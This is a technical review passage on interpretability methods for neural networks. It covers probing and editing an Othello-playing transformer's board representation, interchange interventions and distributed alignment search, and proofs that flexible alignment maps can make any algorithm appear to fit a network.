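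In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each tile that players can fill, and the tokens carried no information about which tiles are neighbours. They trained one version on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's top choice for the next move was illegal 93.29 percent of the time before training, 5.17 percent after training on championship games, and 0.01 percent after training on random games. They trained another version without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent, which rules out the possibility that the network was relying on a table of memorized games.

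They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47 percent. On the network trained on random games, linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 percent, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. Non-linear probes on the same network did far better, with an error rate of 1.7 percent at the best layer, or about one wrong tile per board, compared with 26.2 percent on an untrained network. For the championship network, the best error rate was 9.4 percent, or about six wrong tiles per board.

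The probe could read the board from the trained network's activations but failed on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe wasn't computing the board by itself. This evidence is still weaker than it looks, since training might only have preserved the list of moves in a form that made the board easier for the probe to compute.

In the more important experiment, Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked a tile and adjusted the network's activations at the latest move until the probe's output for that tile changed to a different colour. They repeated the adjustment in later layers, which also use information that the first edit leaves untouched. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the board with that tile changed, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Compared with the changed board, the original predictions had an average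 of 2.68 errors, and the predictions after the edit had 0.12.

In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned which moves are legal on these boards from games in which they occurred, so the result is good evidence that it uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

*MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for studying games like Othello, defines a game by a starting board, a validation rule that maps a board to its legal moves, and an update rule that maps a board and a move to the next board. The edits to the network's activations test whether it applies the validation rule to the board it represents. They change the activations at the latest move, and only the next prediction is checked, so they don't test whether the network uses one board to compute the next. The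 results therefore aren't evidence that the network represents how the board changes.

### Mine, yours and empty

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was inherently non-linear. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the original probes had been trained to predict the wrong quantity. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white.

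| Method | Labels | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label for the tile at that point in the game | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The lamp's rule explains the difference. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. Its colour is therefore the XOR of two facts, which no weighted sum can compute. The non-linear probes were computing this XOR themselves. A linear probe that could recognize empty tiles but had to guess the colour of every disc would be right about 76 percent of the time, close to the 75 percent in the table.

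This strengthens the evidence that the state is readable, because a linear probe is much too simple to compute which discs have changed colour over a whole game. It also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer, instead of adjusting the activations bit by bit. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the original method. When they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

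The result also shows that negative findings can mislead. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network had no good map of the board. People naturally describe an Othello board by colour, but the network alternates between predicting black's moves and white's, and describing pieces relative to the player whose turn it is works for both.

### How the network gets its board

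A person following a game would update the board after every move. This network, like the transformers that simulate the lamp, has too few layers to do this for long. Updating the board move by move through a full game would take about 60 layers, and the network has eight.

Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could read from the Othello network's activations which discs had just changed colour. When they subtracted this "flipped" direction for one disc, the network's predictions mostly matched a board on which that disc hadn't changed, and the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This is the closest the Othello studies come to finding a representation of the update rule. It shows that the network represents the result of a change and uses it, but the network could do this without storing a board and updating it after each move.

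Two other findings also fit a network that recomputes the board at each move instead of carrying it forward. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello network with a single layer, which cannot process the moves one after another. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues sorted tiles by how long ago they had last changed, medium-sized probes did best on tiles that had been stable for some time but not too long. If the network carried the board forward, a tile's state should simply persist until a move changed it.

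Detecting whether a tile is empty is simple. A filled tile never becomes empty again, so the network only has to check whether the tile appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the first attention step does this, and that a linear probe applied after that step could tell empty tiles from full ones with 98.9 percent accuracy.

Working out who owns each disc is harder, and researchers have found many local rules for it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron from earlier work that roughly follows this rule: if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". That is right when B4 and C4 are trapped between A4 and D4. But the rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not who owns them. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the move traps nothing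 along that row, and C4 may still belong to the other player. Other parts of the network then have to outweigh the mistake.

### Local rules for choosing moves

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, which predicted the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one of the later layers, which mostly deal with legal moves, the trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, with an R² above 0.7. When they replaced well-fitted neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

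Singh and colleagues also tested whether particular neurons did what their trees suggested. Suppose a move to H3 can be legal because of discs along a diagonal or along a row. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero and measured the change in the move's probability. Outside the middle of the board, the probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76 percent of cases where a different pattern did.

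The tenfold difference shows that the neurons are fairly specific. But in about two thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other mechanisms must also support it. The trees can't describe neurons that depend on long combinations of tiles, and Singh and colleagues cite work on "flip" circuits that don't follow such rules.

These neurons are not necessarily all heuristics. For a single tile, Othello's actual rule for legal moves can also be written as a list of patterns along rows, columns and diagonals, any one of which makes the move legal. A neuron that detects one of these patterns exactly has a correct piece of the rule. The neuron for A4 is different, because its rule is sometimes wrong. The network seems to lack the general idea of trapping discs in a line, which a person states once and applies everywhere. It appears to have learned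 many separate cases of it, tied to particular tiles.

The network also does not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe could read every tile correctly with the first layer at which the network's own output step would give the right set of legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves were often available at an earlier layer than the full board, and this happened more often as the game went on. The same was true when the probe had to read only the tiles that make each move legal. They suggest that simpler methods work late in the game, when most empty tiles are legal moves.

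However, the network still used its internal board in the second half of the game, since editing that board reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The most likely explanation is that the network combines more than one method, perhaps starting with a rough answer in the early layers and using the board to refine it in later layers.

### Recent tests of the Othello claim

Later work has found the same pattern in larger networks but hasn't settled how they update the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and looked for a linear transformation from one model's activations to another's. They report matches of up to 99 percent,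 even without paired examples to learn the transformation from, and consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes gave.

That seems too strong a conclusion. All seven models learned from the same games, so they could also match because they learned the same heuristics. The alignment supports the claim that the board's layout can be read from the models' activations, but it was found without editing those activations, so it can't show what information the models use.

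Their tests of moves fit the hypothesis less well. With the full set of random games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time when it had to produce one move, but the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when it had to produce two in a row. If the second move were as reliable as the first, the error rate for the pair would be below 0.2 percent. A model with an accurate representation of the board and a general update rule should not make so many more errors when it produces one extra move.

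Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, probed the network's activations for the rules of the game rather than the state of the board. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto occupied tiles, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. The first result is unsurprising, because the network's task is to output the legal moves. The second is more informative, though the kind of violation follows from the board and the player's turn, which earlier probes could already recover.

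Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into games and measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. The size of the shift identified illegal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. It worked better for moves that trap nothing (0.76) than for moves onto occupied tiles (0.60). So the activations respond at least weakly to a broken rule. This is a correlation, and Cao and colleagues leave for future work whether changing the activations would make the network break a particular rule.

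### An accurate map with unreliable moves

The Othello network trained on random games represents the board in its activations, where it can be read, and uses that representation to predict moves. There is no comparable evidence that it computes each board from the previous one, and there is a good deal of evidence that it works out the board, and many of its moves, from local rules. A network can therefore represent a process's state accurately without having a general model of how the process works. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this possibility in their discussion of approximate models, citing the Othello network as a case in which a world model exists but brittle heuristics still contribute to the predictions.

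In the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity attacked with adversarial games, even the link between a network's internal representation of the board and its moves looks weak. They trained probes to read the position of the pieces from the networks' activations. When an adversarial game led a network into an illegal move, the board the probe read matched the real position better than the move did. They also trained some networks both to predict moves and to make the board readable, expecting a better representation to produce better moves. These networks followed the rules hardly any better than the others.

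## Changing activations to see whether a state is used

The Othello edits pushed activations towards a value a probe had defined. In an interchange intervention, researchers instead copy activations from the network's run on another input and use an explicit algorithm to predict what the output should become.

### Swapping activations between two runs

The procedure has five steps:

1. State a candidate algorithm. For the lamp, this could be "keep one bit and flip it at each press".
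2. Choose the activations that might hold one of its variables, such as the bit after step 2.
3. Run the network on a source input and record those activations.
4. Run the network on a different input, the base, but replace the chosen activations with the recorded ones.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and compare its output with the network's.

Suppose the base input is 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 is a press and 0 is a pause, so the lamp's states are 1, 1, 1, 0, where 1 is lit and 0 is off. The source input is four pauses, so the lamp stays off throughout. If the chosen activations carry the lamp's state, swapping them after step 2 replaces "lit" with "off". The pause at step 3 then leaves the lamp off, and the press at step 4 lights it.

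| | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base input, no swap | 1 | 0 |
| Swap in a network that carries the state | 0 | 1 |
| Swap in a network that recounts the original inputs at every step | 1 | 0 |

The table omits step 2 because the reading there could change in both networks.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the lamp's base and source sequences are random, the lamp's state after step 2 is the same in both half the time, and in those cases the swap doesn't change the algorithm's output. A network whose output never changes after a swap therefore scores 50 percent, so accuracy should be compared with that baseline.

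The ideal behind this score is causal abstraction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it with an alignment map τ, which translates the network's values into the algorithm's. An algorithm H is an abstraction of a network L if, for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate,

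τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm: intervening on the system and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. They also note that interchange interventions set a variable only to values that some actual input produces. A score of 100 percent therefore supports the algorithm only for the tested inputs.

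### Finding a variable spread over many activations

A network doesn't have to keep each variable in its own activations. In an example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, a network should output "true" only if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees and outputs "true" if the new coordinates sum to more than 1.8.

With p = 0 and q = 1, the coordinates are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is "false". With both inputs at 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true". Suppose a tester thinks the first coordinate stands for p and replaces the −0.34 in the first run with the 0.60 from the second. The output should become "true", but 0.60 and 0.94 add up to only 1.54, so it stays "false". If the tester undoes the rotation before the swap and restores it afterwards, the output becomes "true". The network represents p separately, but along a direction that combines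 both activations.

Distributed alignment search looks for such directions automatically. It learns a rotation Q and makes the swap in the rotated activations:

h_new = Q⁻¹((I − D)Qh_base + DQh_source)

Here h is the list of activations, I leaves every direction unchanged, and D keeps only the directions assigned to the variable. The search adjusts Q, without changing the network's weights, until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version that also sets aside directions for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. In the original method, researchers had to find the right number of directions by trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the number.

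Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the search on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm for this task has two variables, one for each pair, that represent whether its objects match. The search found directions for these variables with up to 100 percent accuracy, while the best assignment to groups of whole neurons reached 73 percent. These figures are the best of three searches, measured on the same swaps that guided the search.

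As a check, the search was run on untrained networks, which answered at chance. It couldn't raise the accuracy in small untrained networks, but it could in those with far more activations than the 16 numbers in their input. A high score from a very wide layer is therefore more convincing if an untrained network of the same width scores low.

A search can score perfectly and still misidentify what the activations contain. In a second experiment, the task for BERT, an early language model, was to determine whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found directions that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with 100 percent accuracy. But a further search within those directions found a way to swap the identity of one word alone, with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. The network stored the two words there and computed their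 relation later. When the same check was run on the network that compares pairs of objects, accuracy was no better than chance, so that network did seem to store only whether the pair matched.

The same confusion can arise with the lamp. Suppose a network stores the list of presses up to step 2, and later steps read that list instead of the original inputs. Swapping in the list "0, 0" gives the readings 0, 1, the same as for a toggle. The tester can tell the two apart only by swapping one press within the stored list, because a toggle stores a single bit with no separate presses to swap.

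### A count that is carried or recomputed

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) used these methods to compare how different networks count. Each network receives between 1 and 20 items followed by a trigger token. It must then output the same number of response tokens and stop. Training left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, and all the networks in the main comparison exceeded 99 percent accuracy on the task.

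They considered three algorithms:

- One running count goes up with each item and down with each response, and the network stops at zero.
- Two separate counts track items and responses, and the network stops when they are equal.
- The network stores no count. At every step it gives each earlier item a value of +1 and each response a value of −1, and adds them all up again.

Suppose the base has three items and one response so far, so two responses remain. The source has two items and one response, so one remains. If the network keeps a running count of the responses remaining, swapping in the source's count should make it stop after one more response. A swap was scored as correct only if the network got every remaining token right.

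| Network | Running count | Separate counts (items, responses) | Value of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.95 | 0.48, 0.42 | – |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.99 | 0.54, 0.54 | – |
| Transformer without position labels | 0.11 | – | 0.88 |
| Transformer with position labels | 0.13 | – | 0.80 |

These figures are interchange intervention accuracies for a version of the task with three types of item, using a rotation as the alignment map. The recurrent networks fit the running count, while the transformers fit recomputation much better than the running count. Both kinds of network solve the task almost perfectly, so their outputs could not have shown this difference.

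Swaps of the GRU's count failed more often when they involved large counts, or when the base and source counts were far apart, so the count is not quite like an integer in a computer program. Grant and colleagues call such variables "graded", and note that people make similar errors when they compare numbers.

The transformer with position labels can also take a shortcut, because position in the sequence partly reveals how many items it has seen. When the researchers scattered filler tokens among the items to break this link, the accuracy for the value of each token rose from 0.80 to 0.935. They also worked out how a one-layer transformer without position labels could compute the sum in its attention step. In a trained network on a simplified version of the task, they added and removed single contributions to that sum, and the network's stopping point changed as predicted every time.

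### Different algorithms from the same training

Training the same architecture on the same task doesn't always produce the same algorithm. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) further trained language models to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one. Most were Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

To see which algorithm a network had learned, they compared two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran the altered sequence, restored the original activations of all tokens up to some point in one layer, and measured how far the network's probabilities moved back towards the original answer. Each algorithm passes information between tokens in its own way, so each predicts how many tokens the researchers have to restore. For eight rearrangements, the predictions are:

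| Algorithm | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply one rearrangement per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Combine neighbours, doubling the group each time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Combine everything in layer 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Some networks showed the doubling pattern, which fits the shortcut that combines inputs in pairs.

Other networks first computed the parity of the arrangement in their early layers, then used the doubling method for the rest of the answer. Parity is whether it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps to reach the arrangement. It behaves exactly like the lamp, because an odd rearrangement switches it and an even one leaves it alone.

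The restoration test distinguishes the two methods when the original and altered answers have different parities. In a parity-first network, restoring part of the sequence after the early layers did not correct the parity, even when it restored other aspects of the answer. When the two answers had the same parity, the doubling pattern returned.

Other evidence pointed the same way:

- In parity-first networks, linear probes could read the parity from early layers. In the others, they could read it only at the final layer or not at all.
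- Some attention heads, the units that select which tokens to take information from, looked mainly at odd rearrangements. In the three-object task, the clearest head in a parity-first network did so at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3 percent in a network of the other kind.
- On sequences longer than those in training, parity-first networks kept getting the parity right after they had begun to get the full order wrong. In the others, both failed at the same length, which was usually later.

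The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between pure doubling and the parity-first method. Pythia models tended to use pure doubling if they had already learned from ordinary text, and the parity-first method if they started from random weights. Training a model to predict parity before the main task led it to learn the parity-first method, even if it was a Pythia model that would otherwise have used pure doubling.

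They found no evidence that any network applied the rearrangements one after another or combined them all at once. However, they warn that a network using a given algorithm must show the matching pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the network uses that algorithm, and the real mechanism is probably more complex. Their scores also measure something different from those of Grant and colleagues. Restoring a whole stretch of activations shows where information about the first rearrangement has reached, but it doesn't isolate the variable that holds that information.

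### Networks built to use a known algorithm

Researchers rarely know what algorithm a trained network uses, so they can't easily check whether their methods find the right one. The program Tracr turns a hand-written algorithm into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, so the network doesn't closely resemble one trained on data.

Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, produces more realistic networks. Engineers choose an algorithm and assign each of its variables to a part of the network. During training, they make matching swaps in the algorithm and the network, and penalize the network when the two outputs differ. They also train the network to give the right answers without swaps.

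A network can meet these demands and still use parts that have no role in the algorithm. Suppose a lamp network adds the number of presses, stored in one part, to its stored bit, then subtracts the same number, stored in another part. The two counts cancel, so every swap of the bit has the right effect. But replacing only one count with its value from a run with a different number of presses changes the output.

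Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore developed a strict form of interchange intervention training that also swaps activations in parts of the network with no assigned variable, and penalizes the network if its output changes. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap had the intended result 100 percent of the time on validation data. When they left out the extra penalty, some unassigned parts affected the output much more than they should have. So even perfect interchange intervention accuracy on an algorithm's variables doesn't show that the algorithm accounts for everything that affects the output.

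The strict form may leave a gap too, because it swaps only one unassigned part at a time. In a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher named Evan speculates that a network could keep the same information in several unassigned parts and ignore any copy that differs from the others. Evan's version includes each unassigned part in the swap with a probability of 50 percent, so it often swaps several at once. The training can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt with 30 more programs. Eight yielded usable networks, 21 yielded networks that didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one took too long to compile.

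Gupta and colleagues knew the answer in advance, so they could test automatic tools that search a network for the parts responsible for a behaviour. A tool called ACDC clearly outperformed one version of another tool, subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons on other networks had been much less clear. A third tool, edge attribution patching, did poorly in its basic form, but a modified version came close to ACDC. These results show that such tools can differ greatly in reliability, but they don't directly test distributed alignment search. A network trained to keep each variable in an assigned part may also be easier to analyse than an ordinary one.

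### When a swap does not have the predicted effect

If a lamp network still outputs 1, 0 after the swap, that result alone doesn't show whether the tester swapped the wrong activations or tested for the wrong variable, or whether the network has no such variable.

Grant and colleagues found a clear case of intervening in the wrong place in an LSTM with only 20 activations. Two of these closely tracked the count, but swapping both gave the predicted result only 40 percent of the time. Swapping along a single direction, found by searching across all 20, raised this to 83 percent. The network did represent the count, but it was spread over more than those two activations.

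To rule out this explanation for the transformers' low scores, Grant and colleagues replaced the first layer's entire output at one response token with its output at a response token in another sequence. In a two-layer transformer, a running count that later tokens use would have to be in that output, because the second layer's output can't reach other tokens. The network continued as it would have without the swap in 96 percent of trials, and in 95 percent when the sequences included filler tokens. This is strong evidence that the response tokens don't carry a running count, and it doesn't depend on finding the right directions. Later steps may still read a total stored at the trigger token, which the swap did not change.

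Testing for the wrong variable can also make a network seem to have no relevant variable. In the network that compares pairs of objects, swaps based on the identity of the first object had the predicted effect only about half the time, which is roughly chance. Anyone who tested only that variable would have missed the ones the network used.

The algorithm was harder to identify when Grant and colleagues used the same token for items and responses. The GRU still solved the task, but when the map was a rotation, the running count scored only 0.37, and the separate counts scored 0.25 and 0.40. A plot of the GRU's activations suggested another algorithm, in which the network moves along a fixed interval during the responses, in steps whose size depends on the number of items. This algorithm scored only 0.58.

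The researchers then allowed the directions for different variables to meet at any angle, whereas a rotation keeps them perpendicular. The running count now scored 0.99, and the separate counts scored 0.97 and 0.98. The running count is the difference between the separate counts, so a more flexible map can apparently express either algorithm in terms of the same activations. The high scores show that researchers can control the network through either set of variables, but the scores no longer show which algorithm it uses.

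## How flexible the map from network to algorithm may be

When Grant and colleagues let the directions in their linear map meet at any angle, two different counting algorithms fit the same network almost perfectly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, including a nonlinear one, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. Under those assumptions, a perfect score in a swap experiment is no evidence about how the network works unless something limits the map.

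### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers the usual kind of swap, which sets a variable only to values that actual inputs can produce. It makes five assumptions:

- The inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would make the rest of the network produce it.
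- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own activation, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. For example, they prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third assumption can fail in language models, which may be unable to produce some tokens, but this seems rare in practice.

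A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a network receives two steps of input and reports whether the lamp is lit. Somebody proposes that it uses this odd algorithm: set a variable A to 1 if there was a press at both steps, then output "lit" if there was at least one press and A is 0. The algorithm gives the right answers, and a map can make the network fit it whatever the network really does:

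1. Number the four inputs: no press is 1, a press at step 2 only is 2, a press at step 1 only is 3, and two presses is 4. Each has its own pattern of activations.
2. Translate each pattern into two coordinates, one for A and one spare, and write the input's number in both. A press at step 1 only becomes (3, 3), and two presses become (4, 4).
3. Now swap A from a run with two presses into a run with a press at step 1 only. The result is (4, 3). The 4 shows that A should be 1, and the 3 shows what the base input was, so the algorithm's output should be "dark".
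4. No ordinary run produces (4, 3), so the map can translate it back into any unused pattern of activations. Choose one that makes the rest of the network output "dark".
5. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs.

Every swap now has the predicted effect, but only because the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only a distinct pattern for each input and some pattern that leads to each output. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Even with infinitely many inputs, the codes and unused patterns don't run out, because there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

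### Random networks that pass the test

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, and a lookup table would be useless for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and tested them on swaps they had not used in training. Their most flexible maps were reversible neural networks, whose depth and width they could vary.

They first returned to the task of saying whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With a flexible map, they could control the variables for the two comparisons with almost perfect accuracy in all three layers. With a linear map, the variables were much harder to control in the third layer than in the first two, so a researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network has finished using them by then.

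They also tried networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most flexible map still reached more than 80 percent accuracy in the best of five runs. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that gives the right answers. Simpler maps reached higher accuracy as training went on.

The second task, indirect object identification, is more like ordinary language. A text introduces two people, and one of them gives something to the other, as in "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to". The language model should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The algorithm outputs B in the first case and A in the second.

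Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, swapping activations in the middle layer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, yet the flexible maps reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. Accuracy on the two smallest models was lower after full training than before any training, possibly because their activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes information harder to extract.

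For the largest model, the complexity of the map mattered more at some stages of training than at others:

| Map | When the algorithm fits the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Almost perfectly at every stage, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Almost perfectly at most stages, with a dip at training step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfectly, but only later in training |
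| Linear | Almost perfectly, but only at the end of training |

The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear map's score followed the model's performance fairly closely, while the 8-layer map's score was almost unrelated to it. Most likely, the 8-layer map learned the task itself. A random network preserves the names in the text, so a sufficiently powerful map can compute their order and select activations that lead to the right name.

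Even the flexible maps failed for one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object for later comparison in the task with two pairs of objects. Their accuracy stayed around 50 percent, no better than guessing. The network had retained the information, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activations. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps fit those swaps with more than 99 percent accuracy, but a map trained on 1.28 million swaps couldn't exceed 55 percent even on its own training data.

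They suggest that the map was too small for the complicated function it needed. The network had also made the function harder to learn by bringing together inputs that gave the same results in both comparisons. In the raw data, the closest such inputs were about twice as close together as the closest inputs with different results. In the third layer, they were about 45 times closer. So in practice a limited map can still fail, and whether it does depends partly on what the network has learned.

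### Many algorithms for one network

The lamp network with two inputs shows how many algorithms an unrestricted map allows. Some algorithms compute one yes-or-no variable from the inputs, then compute the output from that variable and the inputs. There are 14 ways to define the variable without making it constant. For each, the lamp's behaviour fixes the output in ordinary runs, but there are 16 possible rules for what happens when somebody changes the variable. That makes 224 algorithms, or 112 if swapping the names of the variable's two values doesn't count as a difference. By the theorem, the same network can be mapped to any of the 112, including seven in which the variable has no effect on the output.

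Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Finding an algorithm that passes the test therefore doesn't rule out others that would also pass.

Even a simple map can hide a real difference. Geiger and colleagues compare two circuits for the task with two pairs of objects. The first circuit checks each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. The second checks the first pair and separately calculates the final answer from all four objects, without ever checking the second pair by itself.

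One can still define a variable for the second pair in the second circuit. The final answer is "yes" when the two pairs give the same result, so the second pair matches exactly when the first pair's result equals the final answer. To set this variable to "match", one replaces the rule for the final answer with a rule that copies the first pair's result. With this translation, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm.

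But if the part that checks the first pair breaks, the first circuit starts giving wrong answers, while the second doesn't, because its final answer never depended on that part. Whether the circuits have the same causal structure therefore depends on which operations count as interventions. They are equivalent if interventions can replace any rule with any other, but not if interventions can only damage or overwrite the existing parts.

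### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

Limiting the map to rotations doesn't solve every problem. Suppose a lamp network has three activations at some layer:

- The first is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark, but nothing later in the network uses it.
- The second is always 0 in ordinary runs.
- The third is also 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark.

The output is twice the second activation plus the third. The second is 0 in ordinary runs, so the output then depends only on the third. Suppose a tester takes the direction that weights the first two activations equally and replaces the base run's component along it with the source run's. The base run has the lamp lit, with activations (1, 0, 1), and the source run has it dark, with activations (0, 0, 0). After the swap, the activations are (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0, or "dark". The swap also works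 when the base is dark and the source is lit, so the tester gets 100 percent accuracy without changing the third activation, which normally determines the output.

In a 2024 paper, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called such cases "interpretability illusions". The swap takes information from a part of the network that has no effect and uses it to drive a normally inactive pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating swaps, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causality.

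The direction in the example can be used to control the output, so it is a cause in the interventionist sense. But it doesn't explain the network's ordinary answers, because the second activation never varies in ordinary runs. Holding that activation at 0 would leave all those answers unchanged, while holding the third at 0 would make the network always output "dark".

The swap also gives the second activation a value, −0.5, that it never has in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about swaps that push activations outside their normal range. An unusual value can be harmless. Setting the first activation in the example to 0.5 has no effect, because nothing uses that activation. But an unusual combination may cause behaviour that the network would otherwise never show. The proof by Sutter and colleagues uses this possibility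 by sending every mixed pair to a pattern of activations that ordinary runs don't produce.

A tester can look for the problem by measuring how far the activations after a swap are from those in ordinary runs. In the example, checking the second activation alone would be enough. But in a network with thousands of activations, a combination can be unusual even if each value is within its normal range.

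### Whether the test assumes its conclusion

Richens and colleagues raise a different objection, that using consistent changes in behaviour as proof of a world model "risks circular reasoning". Researchers change a network's supposed world model and check whether its behaviour changes consistently, as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions. An agent that does so across enough interventions must already have a causal model, according to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt.

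The objection doesn't apply if researchers measure consistency instead of assuming it. Swaps can fail, as they did for the running count in transformers. Richens and Everitt's theorem also concerns changes in the environment that the agent is told about, whereas a swap changes the agent's own activations, so an agent could respond well to one and badly to the other.

However, distributed alignment search builds in some of the consistency it reports, because it chooses the map that makes the network's behaviour match the algorithm most often. With an unrestricted map, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues guarantees success, so the test becomes fully circular. Richens and colleagues similarly note that supervised methods in general can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or partly in each.

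### Whether linear maps are a reasonable limit

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that loose mappings make computation trivial, as an objection to simple accounts of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. David Chalmers and others answered that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the new theorem is a stronger version of the argument, because it applies even with this causal requirement.

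They point out that the maps in the proof are complicated and artificial, and say that Sutter and colleagues found them strikingly hard to learn. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but reversible networks learned highly accurate maps for the comparison algorithms and for indirect object identification. So we can't rely on the maps being hard to learn as a safeguard.

The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps. One reason comes from neuroscience, where researchers often assume that if a weighted sum can extract some information, later parts of the system can probably use it too. The same reasoning suits neural networks, whose layers take weighted sums of their inputs. A good deal of evidence also supports the restriction. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and game playing that found useful variables with linear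 methods. These include the work of Nanda and colleagues on the Othello board, whose representation in the network had at first seemed non-linear.

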